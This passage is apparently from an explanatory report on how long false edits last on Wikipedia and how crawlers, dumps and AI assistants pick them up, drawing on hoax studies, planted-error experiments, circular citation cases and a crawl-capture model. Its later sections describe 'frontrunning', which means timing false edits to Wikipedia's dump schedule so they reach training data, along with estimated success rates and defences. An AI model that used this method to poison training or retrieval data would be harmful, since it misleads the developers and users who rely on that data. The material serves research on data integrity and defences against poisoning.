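There are few more recent figures on the bots. According to an August 2023 task on Wikimedia Phabricator, newer data showed ClueBot NG making far fewer edits than the roughly 2,500 to 5,000 a day reported in an earlier paper. Developers wondered whether someone had changed the bot's settings. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that vandalism is removed more slowly, since edit filters may now block more of it before it goes public, or other patrollers may revert it first. The edit count also overstates the number of reverts, because each time the bot reverts someone, it also posts them a message, which counts as another edit.

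Another task on Wikimedia Phabricator describes a plan to compare Automoderator's decisions with those of existing bots. The developers estimate that about 1% of Automoderator's reverts would be mistakes at the threshold they had in mind. They approximate mistakes by counting bot reverts that a third person later undoes, so an honest edit that a bot wrongly removed would count as a correct revert if nobody noticed. The estimate doesn't measure how quickly Automoderator removes vandalism. There also seems to be no published measurement of whether temporary accounts have made removal faster or slower.

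### Edits that nobody noticed

All these measurements cover only false edits that someone reverted or at least noticed. A false edit still in place when the data end looks the same as an honest one, so it isn't counted. The invented claim about Amelia Bedelia would have been missing from all these measurements for years.

The size of the error depends on how many false edits anyone ever reverts:

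Share of all false edits removed within a given time = share ever reverted × share of reverts made within that time

If editors eventually revert 90% of false edits, the share removed within five minutes falls from 50% to 45%. If they revert 60%, it falls to 30%, and only 54% of false edits are removed within a day. If they revert fewer than half, the median false edit is still in place when the study ends, even though the median revert takes five minutes. Editors probably revert close to 100% of obvious vandalism, so the unadjusted figures should be about right for it. The share of subtle alterations that editors ever revert can't be determined from page histories.

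Most edits still standing are honest, and the page history doesn't mark the false ones. Researchers therefore can't record that each surviving false edit has lasted at least a certain time, as medical researchers do for patients who outlive a study. People can't easily pick out the false edits either. When Priedhorsky and colleagues sorted 308 incidents of damage by type, all three judges agreed that an incident contained misinformation in only 28 cases, and in another 64 only one judge thought so. They disagreed this often even though they were looking for damage in edits that someone had already reverted.

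*Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer Production Systems* (2025) also leaves out the time before anyone notices an error. It covers 4,473 quality problems on Wikipedia and measures how long each took to resolve after someone had detected it. That is a sensible way to study how editors work through known problems, but if a wrong year stood for three years and an editor fixed it the day after somebody flagged it, its cleanup time would be one day.

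A study can also underestimate removal times if its data ends too soon. During ClueBot NG's outages, editors reverted a smaller share of the edits at first and caught up later. Data that stopped when an outage ended would have left out the late reverts.

*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide to studying the site's neutrality policy, advises researchers to treat an edit that lasts seconds quite differently from one that many readers see, and warns that later edits may restore removed content. If someone restores the false Tarnbrook date twice after volunteers remove it, a study may record three short survival times, although the total exposure time is the sum of all three. Researchers can add these up from the page history. To count the false edits that nobody reverts, however, they need to know in advance which edits are false, as they do when they plant the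 errors themselves.

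## How long do plausible false claims last?

Plausible false claims on English Wikipedia tend either to disappear within a day or to stay for a long time. In the best-documented test, editors removed 15 of 36 invented claims within 21 hours, and the rest were still on the page after 48 hours. Hoax articles follow a similar pattern, and about one in a hundred of those that editors eventually discover lasts more than a year.

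### Planted errors

Few researchers have planted errors in Wikipedia to see how long they last, and people disagree about whether anyone should do this to a volunteer project. Alexander Halavais, then a professor at the State University of New York at Buffalo, tried it in 2004. He made 13 changes to 13 pages, some obvious and some subtle, and planned to fix whatever was left after a couple of weeks, according to a blog post by CommerceNet, a technology consortium. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes two of the subtler changes, which claimed that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years and that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for editing. Halavais expected the obscure errors to last, but volunteers removed all 13 within three hours.

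However, Halavais made the changes under a single pseudonym. An editor who catches one false edit can open a list of the account's other changes, so the 13 removals may all have followed from one discovery. That makes them weak evidence about how long a single wrong date like Tarnbrook's would last.

The philosopher P.D. Magnus, in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), ran a larger test. In November and December 2007 he added invented claims, mostly a sentence or two long, to 35 articles, nearly all of them about philosophers. One article received a second claim later, which makes 36. He published the wording and fate of each in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, and counting the entries gives these totals:

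| Outcome at 48 hours | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reverted | 15 | 42% |
| Flagged, but still on the page | 3 | 8% |
| Untouched | 18 | 50% |

An editor who flags a claim adds a marker such as "citation needed" but leaves the sentence in place, so a crawler or a live fetch would still copy it. The 15 reverted claims lasted a median of about two hours, and all but one were gone within eight hours.

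Editors left some odd claims untouched, including that Karl Popper said nothing prepares the mind for philosophy like milking a cow, and that the young Jeremy Bentham wrote a series of dialogues between a boy and a wise tiger. They took nearly eight hours to remove the claim that Hegel, while drunk, had run naked through a foyer chanting the Lord's Prayer in Latin.

Editors did not always remove claims because they thought them false. One deleted a nickname for Martin Heidegger as a "trivial assertion". Another removed some paintings attributed to Michel Foucault, then left a message objecting to the lack of a source. Neither complaint fits the Tarnbrook edit very well, since articles normally include a founding year and the visitor added no new sentence.

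The false claim that David Hume had taken up wrestling narrowly counts as untouched. Almost 52 hours after Magnus added it, a vandal filled part of the article with sexually explicit nonsense. An editor undid the vandalism immediately and flagged the wrestling claim two minutes later. The claim had looked harmless, and the vandalism gave the editor a reason to read the page.

The 42% is probably too high for a lone edit, because editors often found several claims together. The editor who reverted the first claim about John Stuart Mill also reverted the one about Søren Kierkegaard. Magnus waited about an hour and a half, then added a claim that Mill had an affair with a chambermaid. The same editor removed that too and sent a "final warning" to the address Magnus was using. A second editor removed three claims, all about five hours old. A third, whose user page mentioned vandal patrol, removed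 three more in the order Magnus had entered them.

These three people made at least nine of the 15 reverts, so the reverts represent at most nine separate discoveries. If the six claims they reverted after their first finds would otherwise have stayed up, editors would have removed nine of the 36 claims, or 25%. Some of those six would presumably have been caught anyway, so the removal rate for a lone claim of this kind would be between 25% and 42%, though even that range is rough because the sample is so small.

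Magnus (2023) repeated the test, which he admits was crude, in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results". ClueBot NG had begun operating between the two tests, but it detects vandalism largely by wording and would find little to flag in a sentence about a philosopher's hobbies.

### Hoax articles

A 48-hour test can't show how long the untouched claims would have lasted. Hoax articles are more useful here because they leave a dated record when editors finally catch them. Kumar, West and Leskovec, in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected 21,218 articles that an editor had flagged as a hoax and that Wikipedia had deleted after a discussion. They measured the time from a volunteer's first check of the new article to the flag:

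| Time since the first check | Share of known hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | 99% |

The full survival time is a little longer, because it includes the wait for that first check and the discussion after the flag. Volunteers check 80% of new articles within an hour, and 88% of the hoaxes were gone within a day of being flagged.

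Of the hoaxes that survive their first day, half are still unflagged a month later, and 18% last at least another year. The first check removes the clumsy hoaxes. Those that remain have already persuaded one volunteer and may not get another careful reader for a long time.

The figure of 90% in the first hour is probably too high for subtle alterations. Every new article enters a queue where a trusted editor is supposed to judge whether it is genuine, but a changed digit in an existing article only appears in the recent changes list alongside all other edits.

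The table also covers only hoaxes that somebody found. Kumar and colleagues ran a classifier, a program trained to tell hoaxes from genuine articles, over Wikipedia's whole history and found some that nobody had noticed. One was a biography of Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, which had been on the site for six years and 11 months. Each such discovery adds to the number of long-lived hoaxes in the table, and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

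Long-lived hoaxes also have readers. The 1,175 that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day, compared with 3.5 for genuine articles created on the same days, so the typical hoax was only slightly more obscure than the typical new article. One in a hundred had 100 or more views a day. Hoaxes that lasted longer tended to have fewer views per day but more overall, and 24 of them passed 10,000 views in total.

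Kumar and colleagues used five months of Wikipedia's server logs to study how people reached hoaxes. They counted only links that someone had followed, treated all search-engine traffic to an article as one link, and excluded visits around the time the article was created, checked or deleted. The median hoax had no such links, and 7% had five or more. Among hoaxes with at least one, search engines accounted for an average of 35% of the links. Search engines had therefore indexed some of these articles while they were still up, which would be necessary for an assistant's search to find them.

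Kumar and colleagues then compared 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day, with three other groups of articles created on the same dates.

| | Genuine | Genuine but wrongly flagged | Successful hoaxes | Hoaxes caught at the first check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 81 | 134 | 105 |
| Average share of plain text | 58% | 81% | 71% | 92% |
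| Median links to other articles | 12 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Mentioned in another article before creation | About 60% | About 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Creator's account under an hour old | 3% | 25% | 25% | 60% |

The share of plain text is the part of a page left after software strips out the code for links, footnotes, boxes and other markup, so a low share means that the page looks like a finished Wikipedia article. Successful hoaxes look fairly finished, while the genuine articles that editors wrongly suspected often don't, which suggests that editors rely a good deal on appearance. The features in the lower rows are harder to fake because they depend on other articles and on the creator's past. When another article already mentioned a successful hoax at the time it appeared, the mention was less than an hour old in 24% of cases, compared with under 5% for genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect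 that the hoaxers often added these mentions themselves.

The researchers also tested how well ordinary readers could spot hoaxes. They paired 64 successful hoaxes with similar-looking genuine articles to make 320 pairs, and showed each pair to ten paid raters, who had to pick out the hoax without searching the web. The raters were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect the shorter article and the one with fewer links. Only a third of their judgements about the hardest hoax, an invented Malaysian television channel, were correct. Most raters who saw the genuine article on DXMM, a Philippine radio station, thought it was the hoax.

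The classifier got 86% of the same pairs right. When the researchers restricted it to the article's appearance, it got 47%, no better than guessing, as expected for pairs matched on appearance. Its advantage came entirely from information the raters didn't have, such as the creator's earlier edits and how the linked articles connect with each other. An assistant that receives only a page's text is in much the same position as the raters, unless it looks for other evidence.

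Hoaxes may also appear on subjects that people are already looking up. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* examines 83 hoaxes from a public list. For each one, it compares the traffic to the articles that the hoax linked to in the week before the hoax appeared and in the week after:

relative change = (traffic before − traffic after) / (traffic before + traffic after)

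A positive value means the surrounding subject had more readers before the hoax than after it. In 75 of the 83 cases, the value was higher than the average for genuine articles created on the same day, and the mean difference was 0.123. For scale, a value of 0.123 would mean 28% more traffic before than after. The paper's confidence interval for the mean difference, 0.1227 to 0.1234, is implausibly narrow for so few hoaxes, eight of which went against the pattern. Even so, 75 out of 83 is hard to attribute to chance.

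The list is a skewed sample because it includes only hoaxes that lasted more than a month after the first check or that reliable media discussed. Links are also a rough guide to an article's subject, since many lead to general pages such as "United States". If interest in a subject peaks before the hoax is written, some people who might have asked an assistant about it have already done so.

### When other sources repeat the claim

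A false claim that stays up long enough can gain sources. Someone adds it to Wikipedia without a citation, a journalist or author repeats it in an article or book, and a later editor cites that work as evidence for the claim. Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* describes this loop, which Wikipedians call citogenesis.

Jar'Edo Wens, supposedly an Aboriginal Australian god, had an unsourced Wikipedia article for almost ten years, until March 2015. The name looks suspiciously like "Jared Owens". Kumar and colleagues report that by the time editors deleted the article, a science fiction novel had used the name for a character and at least one non-fiction book had listed the god as real. A reader looking for a second source could then have found one in print.

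In February 2012 a lecturer warned a class of British university students against using Wikipedia and mentioned that a friend of his had named himself there as the toaster's inventor. One of the students, Alex, edited the already false sentence to credit Alan MacMasters, the friend sitting next to him, and set the invention in Edinburgh in 1893. According to the BBC investigation *Alan MacMasters*, the *Daily Mirror* soon listed the MacMasters toaster among great British inventions.

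A year after the first edit, Alex created an article about MacMasters, with a photograph of himself that he had altered to look Victorian. He kept adding details, including work on lighting for the London Underground. When other publications repeated his inventions, he cited them in the article, and the inventions "would become fact," he told the BBC. More than a dozen books in various languages named MacMasters as the inventor, as did a Scottish government website. When the Bank of England asked the public who should appear on the next £50 note, MacMasters made a list of 989 eligible names before further checks removed him.

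The hoax ended in July 2022, more than ten years after the first edit, because a 15-year-old boy thought the photograph looked edited. He said so on Reddit, and several people replied that they had used the picture in school presentations. A forum of Wikipedia critics discussed the post, and Wikipedia's editors proposed deleting the article less than 24 hours later. Checking the footnotes would have helped less, because they cited real newspapers and books that named MacMasters.

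Circular citation makes a false claim last longer, because the article appears well sourced and copies elsewhere remain after the edit is reverted. It also makes it less reliable to check a fact by seeing whether several sources agree. If three newspapers each have a one-in-ten chance of naming the wrong inventor and each does its own research, all three will be wrong only one time in a thousand. If they all rely on the same Wikipedia article, they will all be wrong whenever the article is. An assistant that finds the claim in Wikipedia, a newspaper and a book might reasonably treat it as confirmed even though it has only one origin.

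Tracing a claim to its origin takes work. *Wikipedia is an error multiplier* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014) recounts a 2006 case in which some Wikipedia editors were sure they had heard a scientific term before. When they and others looked for evidence, every use of it outside Wikipedia led back to Wikipedia, and the article was deleted. Input says it is practically impossible to know how common such circular sourcing is, because when Wikipedia cites a source that took its claim from Wikipedia, the citation looks like an ordinary footnote.

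### Citations to retracted papers

Some doubtful statements on Wikipedia can be identified from an independent list because they cite retracted papers, which scientific journals have formally withdrawn. Retraction Watch, a news site on scientific misconduct and error, records the dates of retractions in a public database. Researchers can therefore track every Wikipedia citation of a retracted paper, including those that editors never fix.

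Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 833 retracted papers cited 1,181 times across 900 pages of English Wikipedia. Of these citations, 845 (71.6%) initially needed repair. Editors had added 608 of them before the paper was retracted and 237 afterwards without mentioning the retraction. The other 336 citations mentioned the retraction from the start.

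The researchers measured the time from when a paper was both retracted and cited on the page until an editor removed the citation or put a visible warning in the text. They excluded 83 citations that editors had dealt with before the retraction, which left 762. When their data ended on 24 October 2024, 278 of these were still uncorrected. They counted each of the 278 as having lasted at least until then, because using only the 484 corrected citations would have left out many of the slowest cases.

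The median time to correction was 1,344 days, or almost four years. An estimated 67% of the citations were still uncorrected after 1,000 days, and one had lasted nearly 17 years when the data ended. Correction times varied widely by field.

| Field of the retracted paper | Median time to correction |
|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 228 days |
| Social sciences | 724 days |
| Health sciences | 1,846 days |
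| Life sciences | 2,720 days |

The number of people who had edited a page made no detectable difference to how soon somebody corrected a citation to a retracted paper, but an alert about the citation did. RetractionBot compares Wikipedia's references with the Retraction Watch database and marks the retracted ones in the reference list. Shi and colleagues estimate that, at any given time, editors were 2.3 times as likely to correct a citation the bot had marked as a similar one it hadn't. Editors may simply have been more willing to act in the cases the bot reached, but the result fits what happened to Magnus's claim about Hume, which an editor needed some reason to check.

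Retracted papers make up only about 0.03% of the scientific papers that Wikipedia cites. In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026), Laura Kurek, a researcher who was not involved in the study, said that "Wikipedia eventually gets it right", though she thought four years was a substantial delay. Haohan Shi, the study's lead author, replied that the low share mostly reflects how few papers journals retract. Both points seem fair, but only the delay is relevant to how long errors last.

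The four-year median has serious limits as a guide to how long deliberate falsehoods last. Editors added most of these citations honestly, and the pages became outdated when the papers were later retracted. Patrol checks new edits, and a retraction doesn't produce one. The sentence on Wikipedia may also be true, because only about half of the citations that the researchers analysed were to papers retracted for fraud or error. The rest were to papers retracted for plagiarism, authorship disputes or other reasons that don't necessarily make the findings wrong. The researchers also counted a citation as uncorrected if its only warning was in the reference list, where a careful reader would see it.

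These differences suggest that the four-year figure is too long for a planted claim, but another difference suggests that it is too short. A bot checks a public list of retracted papers, and no such list exists for false founding years. The 237 citations added after the retraction are probably the closest match to a planted claim. Each was a new edit that patrollers could have checked, and it cited a real scientific paper whose retraction was already public.

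## How likely is a crawl or snapshot to copy a false edit?

A crawler that visits a page once a day will usually miss a false edit that lasts ten minutes, but it is almost certain to copy one that lasts a month. Outsiders can't calculate the chance for a particular article because search companies don't publish how often they visit it, but a simple model can show how the chance depends on how long the edit lasts and how often the crawler visits. Dumps are easier to study because Wikimedia publishes their schedule, and researchers have used old dumps to estimate how many articles someone could have altered by timing false edits to that schedule.

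### One page and one crawler

The model is an illustration and doesn't describe any company's crawler. It has one wiki page, one false edit, and one crawler that keeps a single copy of the page and replaces it at every visit. The edit stays up for S days. The crawler visits at random times, r times a day on average, whether or not the page has changed. Researchers who study crawling make similar assumptions. *Learning to Crawl* (2019), for example, considers crawlers that return to each page at random times, with a separate average rate for each page.

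To find the chance of capture, divide the survival time into short slices. At one visit a day, the chance of a visit in any given minute is 1 in 1,440. The chance that ten minutes pass without a visit is therefore 1,439/1,440 multiplied by itself ten times, or 99.3%, which leaves a 0.7% chance of capture. As the slices get shorter, the chance of no visit approaches exp(−rS), which means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −rS. So:

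P(capture) = 1 − exp(−rS)

The copy's exposure time is the time for which it shows the false text. On average, rS visits take place while the edit is up. After each of them the copy shows the false text until the next visit, which comes 1/r days later on average. Multiplying the two gives:

Expected exposure time of the copy = rS × 1/r = S

How often a crawler visits does not affect the share of time its copy contains a false edit. A crawler that visits more often copies more false edits, but it also corrects them proportionally sooner.

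This average includes all the edits that the crawler missed, which add nothing to the copy's exposure time. To get the average for captured edits alone, divide by the chance of capture:

Expected exposure time, given capture = S / (1 − exp(−rS))

Suppose the crawler visits the Tarnbrook article once a day on average, and a volunteer restores 1968 ten minutes after the visitor changes it to 1958. The crawler has about a 0.7% chance of copying the false year. If it does, the copy shows 1958 for about a day, roughly 145 times as long as the page did. If instead nobody corrects the year for 30 days, the chance that the crawler misses it is about one in ten trillion. The copy then shows 1958 for 30 days on average, starting and ending about a day later than the page.

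| Survival time | Chance of capture at one visit a day | Average exposure time of the copy, if captured |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 24 hours |
| 1 hour | 4% | 24.5 hours |
| 1 day | 63% | 38 hours |
| 7 days | 99.9% | 7 days |
| 30 days | Almost 100% | 30 days |

With hourly visits, the crawler would capture about 15% of false edits that last ten minutes, and its copy would show each captured edit for about 65 minutes. With weekly visits, it would capture only 0.1%, but the copy would show each one for about a week. Averaged over all the edits, captured or not, the copy would show a false edit for ten minutes in both cases.

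Real crawlers may visit pages on a more regular schedule. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) describes an existing algorithm that visits every page at a fixed rate chosen for that page. If the visits are exactly 24 hours apart, the crawler still has a 0.7% chance of capturing a ten-minute edit, but it captures a one-day edit every time instead of 63% of the time. The average exposure time is still S, as long as the edit's timing is independent of the schedule.

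The rate also differs from page to page, and it isn't always higher for pages that change more often. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) explains that a search engine may keep its copies freshest overall by skipping pages that change too often, presumably because any copy of them goes out of date almost at once. A crawler that stops visiting a page won't pick up new false edits, but it also won't remove any false text it has already stored.

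### A few long-lived edits dominate

Now take 1,000 false edits, of which 990 last ten minutes and ten last 30 days. The expected exposure time of the stored copies is the same as the time the edits spent on the wiki:

- 990 × 10 minutes = 165 hours
- 10 × 30 days = 7,200 hours

The ten long-lived edits are 1% of the total but account for about 98% of the exposure. The two groups would look fairly similar by number of captures, because a crawler that visits each page once a day would copy about seven of the 990 short edits and all ten of the long ones. But a captured short edit stays in the copy for about a day, while a long one stays for about a month.

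In this example, removing all 990 short-lived edits instantly would cut exposure by 165 hours, while finding the ten long-lived ones one day sooner would cut it by 240 hours. For assistants that rely on stored copies, a small improvement in finding the errors that bots miss may therefore matter more than making fast bots faster.

The example uses invented numbers, but the model also works with measured removal times. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* found that editors make half of their reverts within five minutes and a tenth after more than a day. At those speeds, a crawler that visited each page once a day would capture between 7% and 25% of the edits that editors eventually revert. The range is wide because about a fifth of the reverts come between an hour and a day after the edit, and the chance of capture rises a lot over that period. The half that editors revert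 within five minutes adds at most 0.2 percentage points. These figures exclude false edits that nobody reverts, and the crawler would capture practically all of those.

Crawler designers have reason to separate short-lived text from lasting text. *Recrawl Scheduling Based on Information Longevity* argues that short-lived content, such as a quote of the day, is usually not worth crawling because it is gone from the page by the time it reaches the index. A false edit that lasts ten minutes is equally short-lived, but a crawler that finds it on its first visit can't easily tell it from a change that will last.

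### When visits and questions aren't random

Some crawlers revisit a page when they receive a signal that it has changed. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* deals with such signals, which can be unreliable. If a false edit were reverted after ten minutes, a crawler that visited immediately after every edit would copy both the error and the revert, so its copy would show the error for only ten minutes. Wikimedia's paid stream of updates works in much the same way.

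Lost signals upset this balance. Suppose one signal in ten is lost at random and the crawler also makes one ordinary visit a day. The crawler then has a 9% chance (90% × 10%) of receiving the signal for the false edit but not the one for the revert, which leaves the error in the copy for about a day longer. For a false edit reverted after ten minutes, the average exposure time rises from ten minutes to about two hours and 20 minutes. A lost signal can also keep a false edit out of the copy, but that shortens the exposure by at most ten minutes each time.

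Wikimedia has had a similar problem with the table behind its new dumps. It fills this table from a stream of edit notices, and Wikimedia's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* reports that a significant number of revisions were missing or had the wrong details. If the missing revision is a revert, the table's latest text may still be the false version. To fix this, developers compared the last day's revisions with the wiki's database every day, and the whole history every month. A missed revert could therefore stay missing for about a day, or for up to a month if the daily check failed to catch it.

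A website that republishes an article once and never updates its copy can show the error indefinitely, even after the wiki corrects it.

Live fetches are also independent of a crawler's timetable. If one person a day asks an assistant about Tarnbrook, the chance that someone asks during the ten minutes when the page gives 1958 is again 0.7%. But the error then affects only that answer, whereas a captured copy would affect about a day's answers. On average, both routes produce the same number of answers that draw on the false text, equal to the number of questions per day multiplied by S, but with a stored copy most false edits affect no answers and a few affect a whole day's.

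That equality holds only if questions arrive at a steady rate, which they don't during a news story. Suppose people normally ask about Tarnbrook 24 times a day, but one afternoon the company recalls a faulty balance and 600 people ask within an hour. A false edit that lasts ten minutes would appear in an average of 0.17 live fetches on a normal day, but about 100 during the busy hour. The news might also prompt the false edit itself, and bring more volunteers who could remove it. For pages in the news, survival time alone is a poor measure of how many people an error reaches.

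### Edits timed to match a dump

The model also assumes that whoever makes the false edit doesn't know when the next copy will be made. That is usually true of search crawlers, but Wikimedia's dumps were made on a public schedule. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* examines how much that schedule could have helped someone get false text into a dump. The method, which the paper calls frontrunning, is to make the false edit shortly before the dump copies the page, so that even a prompt revert comes too late for that dump.

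The researchers made no edits to test this and worked only from published dumps and records of past edits. At the time, Wikimedia's software took nearly a day to copy English Wikipedia, and it went through the articles in the same order at about the same speed each time. The researchers could therefore predict when it would copy a given article to within about an hour on average. About half of that hour was prediction error, and the rest was uncertainty about when the software had actually copied each article, which the dumps didn't record.

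About 32% of reverts come more than an hour after the edit, so a false edit made an hour before the software copies the article has roughly a one-in-three chance of still being there. The researchers' more careful estimate was much lower, at 6.5% of English articles. An edit can fail because the software has already copied the article or because somebody reverts the edit first. The researchers knew only the interval in which the software had copied each article. They used the start of the interval to decide whether an edit was too late and the end to work out the chance of a revert. Both choices lowered the estimate, so the true success rate for a single well-timed edit could have been higher.

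At the time, dumps came out twice a month, or about every 365 hours. With the paper's mean removal time of 2.5 hours, a dump would copy a false edit made at a random moment about 0.7% of the time (2.5/365). An editor who knew the dump timetable would have had roughly ten times that chance.

The estimate has several assumptions behind it:

- Nobody interferes. In practice, Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks those who cause trouble, and the researchers thought this would probably stop anyone from altering 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The figure is more useful as a success rate for one edit than as a forecast of how much of a dump would be false.
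- The researchers chose the best timing adjustment after seeing the data. They thought that someone with records of more dumps could do about as well in advance.
- Each article gets only one false edit. Repeated attempts would raise the chance for that article.
- False edits disappear as fast as the edits that editors are known to have reverted. A plausible wrong year would probably last longer, which would make it more likely to reach the dump.

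A false sentence in a dump does not necessarily lead to a false answer. The researchers point out that 6.5% is far more than earlier poisoning attacks needed, since some altered 0.01% of the training data or less. But the 6.5% is a share of Wikipedia, not of all the text used to train a model. English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much more varied collection. Even if every word of the altered articles were false, they would make up about 0.1% of the Pile.

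The earlier attacks also used material designed to produce a particular mistake, such as labelling a certain image wrongly. One wrong year among several correct ones is a much weaker influence. The study measured whether false text could get into a dump, but the researchers didn't train a language model on altered articles. They also knew of no real attack that had poisoned a training collection of this size.

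### Dumps in other languages

The researchers repeated the estimate for 35 of the 39 non-English languages in Wiki-40B, a collection of Wikipedia text that developers often use to train multilingual models. They left out German, Chinese and Czech because they couldn't get the dumps they needed, and Tagalog because it had too little data.

The share of articles that someone could have altered ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. It was higher than the English share in 22 of the 35 languages. The median was not much above the English figure, but the highest share was almost four times as large as the English one.

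The researchers explain the differences between editions mainly by timing, so these figures are not mainly a measure of how well volunteers check each edition. A small wiki takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, so it is easier to predict when the software will reach a given article. Some larger editions, including Spanish and Italian, had rates similar to English.

The low figures need care too. Some small editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian, have so few edits that the researchers couldn't narrow down when the software had copied each article. Their cautious method then gave a very low estimate, which doesn't mean that those editions were well protected. The researchers also recognised only some of the reverts in each language, often automated ones, and believed that this made the removal of false edits look faster than it was.

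A false edit to a smaller language edition of Wikipedia may also matter more once it is in a dump, because multilingual training collections tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily than English ones do. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

### Random order and delayed release

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* proposes two changes to how Wikimedia makes dumps. One is to copy the articles in random order. Someone trying to get false text into the dump would no longer know when a page would be copied, and would have to keep the text there for the whole run to be certain. If the run lasted 24 hours and editors removed false text after 2.5 hours on average, the dump would include it about 10% of the time (2.5/24).

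Random order wouldn't make matters worse, even though the 10% is higher than the 6.5% estimated for the predictable system. The researchers deliberately kept the 6.5% estimate low and didn't do the same for the 10%. It is fairer to compare the 10% with the one-in-three chance for an edit made an hour early. The benefit of random order would shrink if someone put the false text back after each revert.

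The other proposal is to delay the release. Wikimedia would copy each article, wait, apply any corrections that trusted editors made during the wait, and only then publish the dump. It would have to ignore everyone else's changes during that time, because otherwise someone could add a false edit or undo a good one. By the researchers' figures, lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would cut the share of eventually reverted edits that remain in the dump from 50% to 10%.

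Delay works best against errors that editors would have removed quickly. In the example with 1,000 edits, a one-day wait would keep out all 990 short-lived edits and none of the ten that last a month. In Magnus's first test, 21 of the 36 invented claims were still on the page after two days, so a one-day wait would have let most of them into a dump. The researchers accept that neither proposal prevents the problem entirely, partly because some articles get much less attention than others.

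Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. Wikimedia has since changed its dumps substantially, but apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* explains that the new system will let the Foundation guarantee a standard of service and shut down the old system. Wikimedia's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* set a target of publishing files with a delay of at most two days. That delay is for processing, and nobody reviews the edits during it. The daily and monthly checks look for missing revisions, so a false edit that was copied accurately passes them. Wikimedia's descriptions of the new system don't mention random order or a waiting period for corrections.

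Moving from two dumps a month to one makes no difference on average for false edits made at random times, because the visiting rate cancels out, as it does for the crawler. But someone who times an edit to catch a dump now has half as many opportunities.

The 6.5% estimate doesn't apply to the new files, because it depended on software that worked through the articles in order. The new system adds revisions to its table as people edit, usually within about an hour. There seems to be no published estimate of how often a timed edit would reach the new files. However, a developer wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that there was no plan to remove the old system's file of article text.

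### Where the text of a dump ends up

Developers mainly use dumps to train language models and to build offline search collections, which are stored documents that a program searches without going online. A false edit in a dump therefore rarely affects an assistant that searches the live web.

Building such a collection takes little work. LangChain, a toolkit for building software around language models, includes a loader that turns a wiki dump into documents. Wikimedia also links to Kiwix files, which are ready-made copies of its wikis for offline use. Databases of facts built from Wikipedia may be updated even less often than the dumps they draw on. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* warns that a false entry could stay in such a database for several months.

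Text from Wikipedia, and from wikis that publish no dumps, can also reach training collections through Common Crawl, a public archive that collects billions of web pages about once a month. Each crawl keeps a page as it was when it was collected. A later crawl may contain the corrected page, but the earlier one still has the false version, so a developer who trains a model on both crawls will include both versions.

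For an offline collection, the visiting rate in the model is how often somebody rebuilds the collection. If a company rebuilds its collection once a year from a fresh dump, a ten-minute edit has about a one in 50,000 chance of being copied. An edit that lasts 30 days has only an 8% chance, so the company will usually miss errors that a daily crawler would be almost certain to copy. But if the Tarnbrook article happens to give 1958 when the company's dump is made, the collection will give 1958 until the company rebuilds it a year later.

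## Have false edits appeared in search panels and voice assistants?

Products from Google, Apple and Amazon have all repeated false edits to Wikipedia. In the most extreme case, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa read out a passage that had lasted only hours on Wikipedia and had been gone for about six months. These cases show that copies of a false edit can remain in use long after the edit is reverted. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people mostly report errors that are offensive or absurd.

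Most search panels (the boxes of facts beside search results) and voice assistants of the 2010s worked more simply than today's assistants. They typically copied a sentence, list or picture from a source and presented it unchanged, so if they selected a false edit, they were very likely to repeat it.

### The Seigenthaler biography

The best-known early case is a false biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler, which someone posted on Wikipedia on 26 May 2005. It linked him to the Kennedy assassinations and claimed that he had lived in the Soviet Union for 13 years. Three days later, a volunteer corrected the spelling of "early" but changed nothing else.

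In his newspaper column *A false Wikipedia 'biography'*, Seigenthaler (2005) counted 132 days until Wikipedia erased the text from the article's history on 5 October. The text left the public page earlier. According to The Signpost's *Retired journalist complains about false biography* (2005), an editor without an account replaced all of it on 23 September, after 120 days, and noted that the previous entry was "bogus". The old revisions stayed in the history until an administrator deleted them in October, which The Signpost dates to the 7th.

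Seigenthaler's son found the same biography on Answers.com and Reference.com. Representatives of both sites told Seigenthaler that their computers copied Wikipedia word for word and never checked whether it was true. The false text stayed on the two sites until about three weeks after 5 October, nearly five weeks after the public Wikipedia page had changed. The sites removed it because Seigenthaler asked, so nobody knows how long it would otherwise have lasted.

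The man who wrote the fake biography later apologised. He had meant it as a joke on a co-worker and had thought Wikipedia was a "gag" encyclopedia, according to *Author apologizes for fake Wikipedia biography*. He hadn't expected anyone to believe the biography for more than a few seconds.

### "Nazism" in a Google panel

On 31 May 2018, less than a week before California's primary elections, Google's panel about the California Republican Party listed "Nazism" among the party's ideologies. Google removed the listing later that day, after Vice News asked about it. The word was already gone from the Wikipedia article.

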